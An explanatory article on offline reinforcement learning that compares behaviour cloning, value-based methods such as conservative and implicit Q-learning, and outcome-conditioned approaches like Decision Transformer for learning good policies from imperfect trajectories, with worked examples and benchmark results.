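# Learning optimal behaviour from suboptimal trajectories: optimality in the objective versus generalisation

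## What it means to learn from imperfect behaviour

Learning from suboptimal trajectories means training a system only on records of imperfect behaviour, with the aim that it acts better than the people or programs that produced them. The records may come from people steering a robot arm with a joystick, hospitals whose doctors treat similar patients differently, older game-playing programs, or the ordinary human writing used to train language models.

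Researchers disagree about how to learn optimal behaviour from suboptimal trajectories. Some hold that training must include a mechanism for estimating which actions are best and favouring them. Others train a model to predict the recorded behaviour, and any improvement on that behaviour comes from how the model generalises.

### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as enough information about the present that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. What the state must include depends on the task. Position, heading and speed may be enough for a car in city traffic, but the designer of a racing car also has to include the tyres and the suspension. In each state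 the agent takes an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and arrives in a new state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of these steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many authors also discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action, written Q, is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. An action's value often differs from its immediate reward. For example, buying a train ticket has a negative reward, but it has a high value if the train goes to the right place.

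In offline learning, the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try an action to see what happens. The policy that generated the data is called the behaviour policy. In practice it is usually a mixture of policies, such as those of several doctors, twenty volunteers, or a hundred successive versions of one program, and the dataset often does not show which of them produced which trajectory.

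Behavioural cloning is the simplest use of such data. It trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. Where there are few states, counting is enough, and Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, write the cloned policy as

π(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s),

where n(s) is the number of times state s occurs in the data and n(s, a) the number of times action a followed it. Where the states are camera images, hardly any state occurs twice, so a neural network replaces the table of counts, and training adjusts the network until it gives the recorded actions as much probability as it can. Either way, no reward enters the calculation.

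### How behaviour falls short

"Suboptimal" covers several quite different faults, and a cure for one can do nothing for another, or make it worse.

Random slips are the mildest kind of imperfection. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, model a recorded action as the action the person intended plus an error, as when someone teaching a robot air hockey presses the wrong joystick button or misses the puck. If the errors vary from one occasion to the next and lean in no particular direction, they will cancel out over many records of similar situations. Sagheb and Losey's model doesn't assume such errors, and allows the errors in a given state to follow any distribution, including a lopsided one.

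A detour reaches the goal by a wasteful route. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives examples from navigation and locomotion, where demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily because their controls are coarse. Each step of a detour can look sensible, and the waste is visible only when the whole route is compared with another. A learner that never compares whole routes therefore cannot detect the waste, and if it copies a hesitant driver perfectly, it will hesitate too.

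A bias that demonstrators share is harder to remove than noise. Noise has temporary causes, whereas a bias comes from how the demonstrator reasons and pushes in the same direction each time, a contrast that *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws in discussing why noise alone cannot model human behaviour. More records from people with the same bias therefore only make the wrong action look better supported. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) includes a small test that simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism, then tried to learn what they wanted by treating them as merely noisy, with the amount of noise fitted to the data. For the optimists, fitting the noise did about as well as leaving it at a default setting, and the results got worse as the optimism grew.

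A demonstrator with partial skill is good at some things and poor at others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates this case from independent error. A lawyer and a cryptographer do not make random mistakes about each other's subjects. They may well share the misconceptions of other non-experts, in which case a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The data still contain the good behaviour, provided that people say more about what they know than about what they do not.

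Some trajectories fail outright, as when a robot hits a wall or leaves the cube it was meant to lift on the table. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, argue that a collision offers no valid action to copy but still shows where the danger lies. Some failures are more informative. For a simulated cube-lifting task, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, collected fifty successes and fifty failures by remote control. They looked for the failures that most resembled successes, on the hypothesis that a near miss shows most clearly what success depends on. Given a label marking each run as a success or a failure, their method used the failures to raise the success rate. Plain behaviour cloning has no such label, so it imitates the failures along with the successes.

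### Where improvement can come from

An explicit optimality term is any part of training or action choice that favours actions with higher estimated value. For example, the agent may compute Q for every available action and choose the action with the largest Q. The training target for a state's value may also contain a maximum over the actions available in the next state. Alternatively, the designer can keep the cloning procedure but give each recorded action a weight that grows with its advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the average for that state.

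A policy improves by generalisation when it outperforms the recorded behaviour without a term for optimality in its objective, because the fitted model does not just repeat the recorded action frequencies. Sagheb and Losey's method is an example. It draws a small region around each recorded action, containing actions the person might have meant, and training can move the demonstration anywhere in that region if this makes the policy simpler and more decisive. Without using a reward, their robot arm learned to hit a puck consistently from demonstrations that sometimes missed it. The gain comes from a preference for simple explanations, and it depends on the errors being scattered around a common intention. If every teacher aimed slightly left, the simplest policy that fits the data would also aim slightly left.

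Another approach is to take the most common action in each state, instead of sampling actions in proportion to their frequency as a plain clone would. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that chess models outplayed the people whose games they were trained on when sampling strongly favoured the most likely moves. It describes this as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning. The approach favours frequent actions, which are the valuable ones only when most people get the move right.

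Many methods mix the two sources. Gammelli and colleagues describe a family of methods that filter the data to keep only the trajectories with the highest returns, weight actions by advantage, or condition the policy on outcomes, training it to predict actions from the outcome that followed and then requesting a good outcome. Of these, only advantage weighting contains an explicit optimality term by the definition above, because filtering and conditioning use the rewards but never estimate the value of one action against another. The distinction is not sharp, however, since a single observed return is already a rough, one-sample estimate of an action's value.

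A method's name seldom shows where its improvement comes from. Wang and colleagues' navigation experiments partly answer that question for implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that estimates action values and then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Trained only on successful runs, it reached the goal in 83.3% of simulated trials, compared with 82.2% for plain cloning of the same kind of data. The difference is smaller than the spread between training runs, which suggests that most of the benefit came from removing the collisions beforehand. Adding the collisions back without distinguishing them from successes lowered implicit Q-learning's success rate to 80.8%, which is also a change within the spread. Wang and colleagues' own method uses collisions to estimate values, while the policy copies only successes, and they report that it lowered collision rates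 without reducing success. In that design, the gain comes both from selecting what to copy and from value estimates that account for collisions.

### Three records

We can count these differences in a very small example with three states (S, T and M), no discounting, no chance events and three records of data.

| Record | Starts in | What happened | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Action a1 pays 5 and leads to M, where action b1 pays 0 | 5 |
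| 2 | T | A step paying 0 leads to M, where action b2 pays 10 | 10 |
| 3 | S | Action a2 pays 8 and ends the run | 8 |

The average return is 23/3, or 7.67. The best plan from S is a1 followed by b2, which has a return of 5 + 10 = 15, but no recorded run follows it. Whoever produced the run from S through M chose well at S and badly at M, which is a case of partial skill. If two-thirds of runs start in S and the rest in T, as in the data, the best possible policy would average (15 + 15 + 10)/3 = 13.33.

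Behavioural cloning counts. In S the data shows a1 once and a2 once, so the clone takes each with probability one half. In M it shows b1 once and b2 once, so again one half each, whichever way the run arrived. A visit to M is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 on average. From S the clone earns

½ × (5 + 5) + ½ × 8 = 9,

and from T it earns 0 + 5 = 5. Over the mix of starts in the data that comes to ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 5 = 7.67, exactly the average of the records.

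The clone does better than the recorded runs from S but worse than the recorded run from T. The recorded runs from S averaged 6.5, and the clone averages 9, which is more than even the best of them earned. The recorded run from T earned 10, and the clone averages half that. Someone who tested the clone from only one start would report either that imitation had surpassed its data, if they chose S, or that performance had collapsed, if they chose T. Both changes occur because the clone mixes the good and bad choices recorded at M and uses the same mix wherever a run began. As a result, one run in four from S follows a 15-point plan that appears in no recorded run, and half the runs from T earn nothing, an outcome never recorded from that start.

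Picking the most common action would not help, since the actions at each choice are equally common in the data. Dynamic programming finds the return of 15 by working backwards from the 10 available at M, but a policy conditioned on returns has no run from S with that return to learn from.

### Why cloning leaves the average where it was

The match between 7.67 and 7.67 is no accident of the numbers. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the general result. They work with a policy's occupancy, which is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state during a run, with later visits discounted if the problem discounts. Take any way of producing behaviour, including one with memory or one that switches between several people. Provided its visits do not pile up without limit, there is a memoryless policy with exactly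 the same occupancy, and the recipe for it is

π(a | s) = occupancy of (s, a) / occupancy of s.

Cloning estimates this ratio by counting. The expected return is the sum of occupancy times average reward over all state-action pairs, so equal occupancy means equal expected return.

In the simplest example of the theorem, a coin toss before each run decides which of two people acts. The state visits over many runs are then a weighted average of the two people's visits. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a single policy can produce the same visits without a coin or memory. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that behavioural cloning on the pooled data produces this policy. In each state, the clone weights each person's action probabilities by the probability that this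 person was the one who got there.

The proof counts visits to each state. These are the runs that start there plus those that arrive from elsewhere, and the arrivals depend only on how often each action occurs in each earlier state. If the clone has the same starting states as the data and takes actions in the same proportions in every state, it therefore visits each later state as often as the data does. In the three records, each of the five recorded steps occurs in one run out of three, and the same is true under the clone. The rewards for those steps are unchanged, so the average total reward per run is also the same.

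The order of steps can change a great deal. In a one-state example from Laroche and colleagues, the original policy repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose it stops on the fifth step. Without discounting, the clone stops with probability one fifth at every step, so its runs last five steps on average, but some end at once and others last twenty. Ghugare and colleagues prove the corresponding point about destinations, that the clone visits the same states overall but may go on from a particular state to different futures from those in the data. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) restates both parts of this result for recent goal-reaching methods. The unrecorded 15 from S and the unrecorded 0 from T arise in the same way, and by the theorem the gains and losses must balance.

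Imitation researchers often describe this limit as a ceiling. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, refers to a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations. The word is too generous for a plain clone of a mixture, because an exact clone matches the average performance of all the demonstrators rather than that of the best one. Laroche and colleagues' result covers a dataset in which every run came from a different version, so it also applies to the log of a program that improved as it played. A clone of that log performs at the average over the whole log, including the early blunders.

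More data of the same kind does not change this. Kumar and colleagues bound the gap between a clone and the best policy by two terms. The first comes from states missing from the data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second depends on how far the recorded behaviour differs from the best behaviour, and it stays the same size as data is added. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that a gap remains. In the example of the three records, one does remain, since a clone trained on a million copies of them would still average 7.67 where 13.33 was possible.

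Giving the clone memory does not help either. If its input is the whole run so far instead of only the present state, it can distinguish at M between runs that began in S and runs that began in T. It then repeats the recorded behaviour for each start, earning 6.5 from S and 10 from T, so the average over the starts is again 7.67.

The result assumes that the clone fits the recorded frequencies exactly, samples from them unchanged, begins from the same mix of starts and acts in the same environment. If rewards are discounted, the counts must be discounted too, or the fit will be slightly off whenever different demonstrators reach the same state at different times. Real clones constantly break these conditions, and often perform worse as a result. For example, a small error can take a robot somewhere no demonstrator went, where its next error is larger. But a policy that learns from imperfect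 records and beats their average must also break at least one condition, whether by smoothing over neighbouring states, favouring common actions over rare ones, or using the rewards to choose what to copy.

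## The view that optimality belongs in the objective

A cloned policy matches the average of its data because it ignores the rewards. The oldest solution is to use the rewards to estimate what each action leads to, and train the policy to prefer the best one. On this view, no recorded trajectory has to be good as long as the good steps appear somewhere in the data, because a correct calculation can combine them into the best policy they allow.

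### Working backwards from the best action

The calculation rests on the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q-learning uses the equation for training by computing the right-hand side from its current estimates, training the left-hand side towards the result, and repeating. Researchers call each step a backup because it carries value back from a later state to an earlier one.

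In the example of the three records, the backup starts at M, where b1 gives a reward of 0 and b2 gives 10, so M is worth 10. At S, a1 is then worth 5 + 10 = 15 and a2 is worth 8, while the step from T is worth 10. Taking the best action in every state gives an average of 13.33, the highest possible, compared with the clone's 7.67. The backup reaches this result even though the only recorded run from S through M took b1.

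Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a general version of this for deterministic environments. Their algorithm is tabular Q-learning with the maximum taken only over the actions recorded in each state. If every recorded step leads either to the end of a run or to another recorded state, as is always true of complete trajectories, the algorithm converges to the best policy that uses only recorded steps. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. Each step needs to be recorded only once, and the result holds however good or bad the trajectories were.

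Taking the maximum at every step also matters. A simpler method estimates the value of each action under the behaviour policy and then takes the maximum once, over those estimates. This is enough in the three records, where M is worth 5 on average, so a1 looks worth 10 and still beats a2, which is worth 8. But if nine out of ten recorded visits to M had ended in b1, M would be worth only 1 on average, a1 would look worth 6, and the simpler method would choose a2 and earn 8. The Bellman equation would still give a1 a value of 15, because a maximum does not depend on how often people chose the best action.

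Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, show the same effect in a small U-shaped maze. Their data contained one optimal trajectory and 99 of random moves, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. With a single round of improvement, the estimated values fell too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. Repeated backups on the same data gave estimates close to the true values.

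### How a maximum goes wrong offline

The equation takes its maximum over every available action, including unrecorded ones. Suppose that M also has a third action, b3, which gives a reward of 2 but was never recorded. A neural network has to estimate its value from similar inputs. If that estimate is 14, the estimated value of M also becomes 14. The next backup raises the estimated value of a1 at S to 5 + 14 = 19 and that of the step from T to 14, and further backups would carry the error to any earlier states. The final policy takes b3 whenever it reaches M. Its return is 7 from S and 2 from T, an average of 5.33, which is worse than cloning.

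This can happen even if the network's errors are not biased upwards. Suppose there are five unrecorded actions at M, each truly worth 8, and each estimate is independently 4 too high or 4 too low with equal probability. The policy will prefer one of them to b2 unless all five estimates are too low, so it chooses wrongly 31 times out of 32. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, see the result and lower its estimate, but an offline agent cannot make this correction.

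Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error, and they demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate the values of actions and another to choose actions with high estimates. In one test, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data was a million steps from an expert. The agent soon learned to prefer actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control. Expert demonstrations don't prevent this error because they contain few examples of what happens when the expert's actions aren't followed.

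### Restraining the maximum

Conservative Q-learning keeps the maximum but lowers the estimates of actions that the data does not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the values to minimise

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

In the first term, the logarithm acts as a soft maximum over all actions, so minimising it pushes down the highest estimates. Subtracting the average estimate for the recorded actions pushes the estimates for those actions back up. The weight α sets the strength of both effects. The second term is the usual error against the Bellman target.

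We can work out the effect at M with a table of values and α = 1. No record gives b3 a target, so its estimate falls until it no longer matters. The estimate for b2 settles near 9 and the one for b1 near 1. The policy still chooses b2, so the estimated value of M is about 9, slightly below its true value of 10. The estimate for the bad action b1, however, is now too high. This fits the paper's theorem, which guarantees that with a large enough α the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value, but doesn't guarantee this for each action. The α that the theorem requires gets smaller as the amount of data grows.

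Implicit Q-learning, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state by minimising

E[ |τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]

over recorded actions only. The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An action better than V(s) therefore counts with weight τ, and a worse one with weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary average, and a higher τ pulls V(s) up towards the best recorded action. Statisticians call this quantity an expectile. The method then trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over chance events, so that a lucky transition does not pass for a good action.

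At M, where b1 and b2 are equally common, V solves τ(10 − V) = (1 − τ)V, which gives V = 10τ. With τ = 0.9, M is worth 9 and a1 at S is worth 14. The unrecorded b3 does not affect V. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the best recorded value as τ approaches 1, but training also becomes harder, so in practice τ stays below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes V as an approximation to the value of better-than-average recorded actions.

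The choice of τ can decide whether the policy chooses the right action. In the earlier case, where nine visits to M out of ten ended in b1, setting τ = 0.7 makes M worth about 2.1 and a1 about 7.1, so the policy wrongly prefers a2. With τ = 0.9, M is worth 5 and a1 is worth 10, so the policy correctly prefers a1. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking and running, where much of the data was already good, and 0.9 for mazes, where they found the higher setting crucial.

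Other methods leave the values alone and keep the policy close to the data. Advantage-weighted regression, from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, starts from a constrained problem: find the policy with the highest expected advantage over the behaviour policy μ, subject to a limit on how far the two may differ. They measure the difference by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. The solution is

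π(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where A is the advantage, β controls how closely the policy follows the data, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To fit it, the designer runs behavioural cloning and gives each recorded action the weight exp(A/β). At M the behaviour policy averages 5, so b1 has advantage −5 and b2 has +5. With β = 5 their weights are 0.37 and 2.72, and the new policy takes b2 88% of the time. It never takes b3, because multiplying by a recorded frequency of zero gives zero.

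Peng and colleagues compute advantages from the returns of the recorded behaviour, so their method performs only one round of improvement on a fixed dataset. Implicit Q-learning first learns values through repeated backups, then uses the same advantage weighting in its last stage.

TD3+BC adds a cloning penalty to TD3, an existing algorithm that was built for learning by trial and error. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

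E[ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much value counts against closeness to the data. The change takes one line of code, plus a rescaling of the inputs, and it matched the best offline methods of its time. By 2023 it had become a de facto standard baseline, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

Fujimoto and Gu also found that average scores can hide unstable performance. With every offline algorithm they examined, the trained policies' performance varied widely from one episode to the next and from one late stage of training to another. The same base algorithm was much steadier when trained by trial and error. They suspected that the policies were reaching states missing from the data, a problem that limiting the choice of actions does not remove.

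### What the guarantees require

Backups can only use rewards that appear in the data. Theorists measure coverage with the coefficient C*, which is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often that pair appears in the data. In the three records, each of the five steps makes up one fifth of the data. The best policy always takes two steps, one of which is b2, so b2 makes up half of its steps. Its ratio is therefore ½ ÷ ⅕ = 2.5, the largest for any step. If b2 were missing from the data, the ratio would be infinite and backups could not recover the value of 10.

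More data is needed when an action's result varies by chance, because the data must show each action often enough to estimate the probabilities. If an action always has the same result, one record of it is enough.

Even complete data is not enough once a neural network replaces the table, as an example with two states shows. State X leads to state Y, Y leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both states are worth 0. The model has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of X as w and the value of Y as 2w, so setting w to 0 would make both estimates correct. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.95, the model estimates Y at 2. Y is always the next state, so the target for both states is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. No value of w makes both estimates 1.9, and the least-squares fit is w = 1.14. Each further round multiplies w by 1.14 again, so the estimates grow without limit even though the data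 contains every transition.

This model lacks Bellman completeness. A class of models is Bellman complete if, whenever it can represent a value function, it can also represent that function's backup. Realizability, a weaker property, requires only that the class can represent the correct value function. This model has realizability, but its backups repeatedly produce functions that it cannot represent, and the fitting errors compound.

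Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct a family of tasks in which small neural networks have the same problem. The optimal values follow a simple line that a few neurons can represent, but the rewards jump up and down from state to state. If the network starts with every value at zero, its first backup equals the rewards, and fitting those takes a number of neurons proportional to the number of states. A larger network may not solve this, because it can represent more functions and must be able to represent all of their backups too. A policy network that only has to represent the best actions stays small in these tasks, provided the data contains optimal trajectories.

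The guarantee depends on completeness, although value-based training often works where nobody has established it. This requirement weakens the claim that a correct backup extracts the best policy from the data. The claim is a theorem for tables, but for neural networks it is unproven, though it has a good deal of experimental support.

### Comparison with cloning an expert

Cloning should be strongest when the demonstrator is an expert. In their 2022 comparison, Kumar and colleagues asked whether offline reinforcement learning could outperform it even then. Their analysis assumes a finite coverage coefficient and a total reward of at most 1 per trajectory, as in tasks where a robot succeeds or fails once. They prove that if the data comes from a perfect expert and nothing can be inferred about unrecorded states, no method improves on cloning in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

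Value estimates can help when the starting states change after data collection, or when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still arrive, but only a few actions will get it through a narrow doorway. In the hall, the learner can use the rewards to find that many actions are good enough, and settle on any of them. A clone has to estimate the expert's exact mix of actions even where the mix does not matter. Kumar and colleagues also show that offline reinforcement learning can gain from a noisy expert, whose mistakes provide examples of how to recover, and that its advantage over cloning grows with task length.

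They tested conservative Q-learning on simulated robot arms that worked from camera images, with scripted experts and the same amount of data for each method. The percentages are success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned conservative Q-learning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
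| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

On the same expert data, the value-based method outperformed cloning by 9 to 32 percentage points. Switching to noisy data added another 41 to 62 points. Most of the difference between cloning an expert and learning values from a noisy one therefore came from the data, although a method that did not distinguish good actions from bad would have benefited little from the extra mistakes.

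The gains on expert data depended on tuning. Without it, conservative Q-learning scored only 22.8% on the open-and-grasp task, well below cloning. The tuning used no new interaction with the environment, and the comparison used cloning's best checkpoint from all of training. Cloning still came out ahead on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, 86.3% to 79.1%, though the difference is about the size of the spread between runs. In a large maze with expert data, cloning reached the goal in 4.8% of attempts and the tuned method never reached it. In a medium maze the two were nearly level, but the value-based method led by 67.0% to 55.2% when the starting points were more varied. These results support the conditions the theory identifies, but not a general rule that value-based learning beats imitation.

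### The cost of a cloning penalty

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a cloning penalty, which keeps the policy near the data, leaves the final policy suboptimal when the recorded actions are suboptimal, however long training lasts. The theorem covers the TD3+BC objective with any finite λ. The value function has zero slope at the best action, but the cloning penalty does not, because the recorded action is somewhere else. The combined objective therefore still has a slope there, and training moves the policy away from the best action.

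The paper tests this on a task with a single decision, where each action is a point in the plane. The best action is (0, 0), and value falls with the square of the distance from it. The dataset contains 10,000 actions scattered around (2, 2). With exact values, the TD3+BC objective has its maximum at 2/(1 + λ) in each coordinate, so λ = 1 gives (1, 1) and λ = 9 gives (0.2, 0.2). A larger λ moves the maximum closer to the best action, but no finite λ reaches it. In the experiments, policies trained with three kinds of cloning penalty all ended between the data and the optimum. The policy whose penalty weighted recorded actions by their value came closest to the optimum.

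The theorem is narrower than it first appears. A squared penalty pulls towards the average recorded action, so if the recorded actions were scattered evenly around the best one, the optimum would stay where it was even though each of them could be suboptimal. The paper extends the result to the KL penalty and to weighted cloning, where the loss comes from the probability that remains on bad actions, like the 12% that advantage weighting left on b1. Always taking the most likely action would remove that loss. None of this applies to the Bellman equation itself. The penalty is there because the estimated values are unreliable far from the data, and removing it brings back the overestimation it was meant to prevent.

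The paper's remedy shows that the balance is delicate. For each state, the method compares the recorded action with one proposed by a slowly updated copy of the policy, and clones the proposal if it is better aligned with the direction in which estimated value rises. A second rule gives less weight to proposals whose estimated value is unusual for that state. Together, the two rules raised TD3+BC's average score on nine simulated walking and running tasks from 75.3 to 87.7. Without the second rule, the average was 74.3, slightly below that of unmodified TD3+BC.

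### Where value-based methods stand in 2026

For several years the standard test was D4RL, a collection of offline datasets with scores scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance. In a 2021 comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, implicit Q-learning totalled 378 over six tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, compared with 304 for conservative Q-learning, 164 for TD3+BC and 100 for plain cloning. On nine walking and running tasks, where the data included many nearly optimal trajectories, implicit Q-learning totalled 692, but cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories gave 666. Repeated backups helped mainly where the data contained few good trajectories or none.

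D4RL no longer separates good methods. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes it as saturated since 2024, and *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) makes it hard again by allowing only 10,000 recorded steps per task. Most recent work uses OGBench, a newer set of simulated tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes its standard version as having 50 tasks, with five goals in each of ten environments, five for locomotion and five for manipulation.

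*Generative Value Classifier* (October 2026) reports a value-based method that succeeds 98% of the time on one group of manipulation tasks, about 65% of the time when a robot arm must arrange two cubes, and 10% of the time with three cubes. It also compares this method with another that differs only in how it learns values. The two performed almost equally well with two cubes, but on the first task of the largest puzzle the new method scored 48% and the other 22%. Better value estimates can therefore greatly improve behaviour when everything else stays fixed.

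Newer algorithms now score far higher than the older ones. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) collects results for the first four two-cube tasks, on which implicit Q-learning scores 27%, 1%, 0% and 0%, while Value Flows, which estimates the whole distribution of possible returns, scores 97%, 76%, 73% and 30%. Navigation scores have also improved. In *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), BFQ scores 91 in a large maze with the four-legged robot and 94 in a medium maze with a simulated humanoid, though that comparison covers only six selected tasks.

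Neither the two-cube results nor the control experiment includes plain cloning, so they show progress among value-based methods but not an advantage over imitation. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does test plain cloning, in a large maze where the agent is a simple moving point. Cloning reached 25% of the goals, implicit Q-learning 34%, and the paper's own value-based method 50%. FBC, apparently a variant of cloning, scored highest, at 71%. IVL, a relative of implicit Q-learning, always reached one of the five goals and never reached another, while FBC reached each of four goals in at least 75% of attempts.

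## The view that it is enough to imitate what succeeded

Plain behaviour cloning copies bad actions along with good ones because the policy's input doesn't include how a run turned out. The simplest fix is to label every run with its result. A run that earned 5 points shows how to earn 5 points, even if it is a poor demonstration of how to earn 15. A policy trained on labelled runs can learn to produce many different results, and its user can request a good one.

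This approach is called outcome conditioning, and its appeal is that training remains ordinary prediction. The learner never takes a maximum over estimated values, so it avoids the overestimation this causes in offline Q-learning.

### Returns as commands

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the usual roles of rewards and actions. Standard methods predict rewards from actions, while upside-down reinforcement learning takes a desired reward and a time limit as inputs and outputs an action.

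The program creates training examples by relabelling past experience. For any two moments in a recorded run, it adds up the reward received between them. It then trains the network to produce the action taken at the first moment in response to the command "earn this much within this time". A run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such pairs, so even one poor run supplies many correct examples.

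The hope was that a network trained in this way would extrapolate to commands such as "get even more reward within even less time". Schmidhuber suggested requesting twice the highest total achieved so far. In that proposal, the agent keeps acting and adds each new attempt to the training data with its true result. Training on these results can correct bad responses to ambitious commands, but a learner with a fixed dataset has no new attempts to learn from.

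In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For every step of every run, they computed the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. They then arranged each run as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The transformer takes the most recent steps as input (30 in most of the video games they tested) and learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it.

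The user gives the trained model a target return and the starting state. The model outputs an action, the agent takes it, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. If the target was 15 and the first action earned 5, the model's next input contains the new state and a target of 10. This repeats until the run ends.

On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for plain cloning. Chen and colleagues suggested that Decision Transformer needs no conservatism because it never optimises against a learned value function, and so never exploits that function's errors. However, they took the conservative Q-learning scores from that method's original paper. When Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, ran conservative Q-learning themselves on a corrected version of the data, it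 averaged 80.6 over the same nine tasks, higher than Decision Transformer's 74.7.

To test whether conditioning does more than select good runs, Chen and colleagues also cloned only the best tenth of the data. On the simulated robots, this did about as well as Decision Transformer. On four Atari games, where they used just 1% of a larger dataset, it did far worse. Cloning the best tenth scored 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score, while Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. Cloning all the data scored 138.9 and 85.2, so discarding most of it made cloning worse. When data is scarce, outcome conditioning can use poor runs to learn how a game works without reproducing their low scores.

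### What to ask for

Emmons and colleagues asked which parts of these methods mattered. They replaced the transformer with a plain network of two layers, which takes the state and the desired outcome as input, and trained it to maximise

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, ω)

over all recorded steps. The outcome ω can be any fact about the rest of the run. They tested two kinds, the average reward from that step onwards and a state that the run visited later. With the right network size and regularisation, this simple set-up was competitive with much more complicated methods.

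The policy's performance depended heavily on the kind of outcome requested. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze (three mazes, with two datasets for each), the policy averaged 53.5 when the request was a location and 25.6 when it was a return. In a simulated kitchen, the averages were 54.0 and 1.0. This is probably because a run shows how to reach every place it passed through, whereas a maze run that misses its goal shows only how to get a return of zero. However, the designer must know what the reward stands for to request a location, which value-based methods don't require. With location requests, the total over the six maze tasks was 321, between the totals that Kostrikov and colleagues reported for conservative and implicit Q-learning.

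Setting a target return gave poor control over the return the policy achieved. One dataset of a walking robot combined runs by a mediocre policy with runs by an expert. After training on it, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The trained policy could reproduce either group of runs but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues therefore tuned the target for every task, which requires trial runs that a truly offline learner cannot make. On data from random actions, which contained no good runs, their return-conditioned policy averaged 3.8 and conservative Q-learning averaged 10.1, though both are poor.

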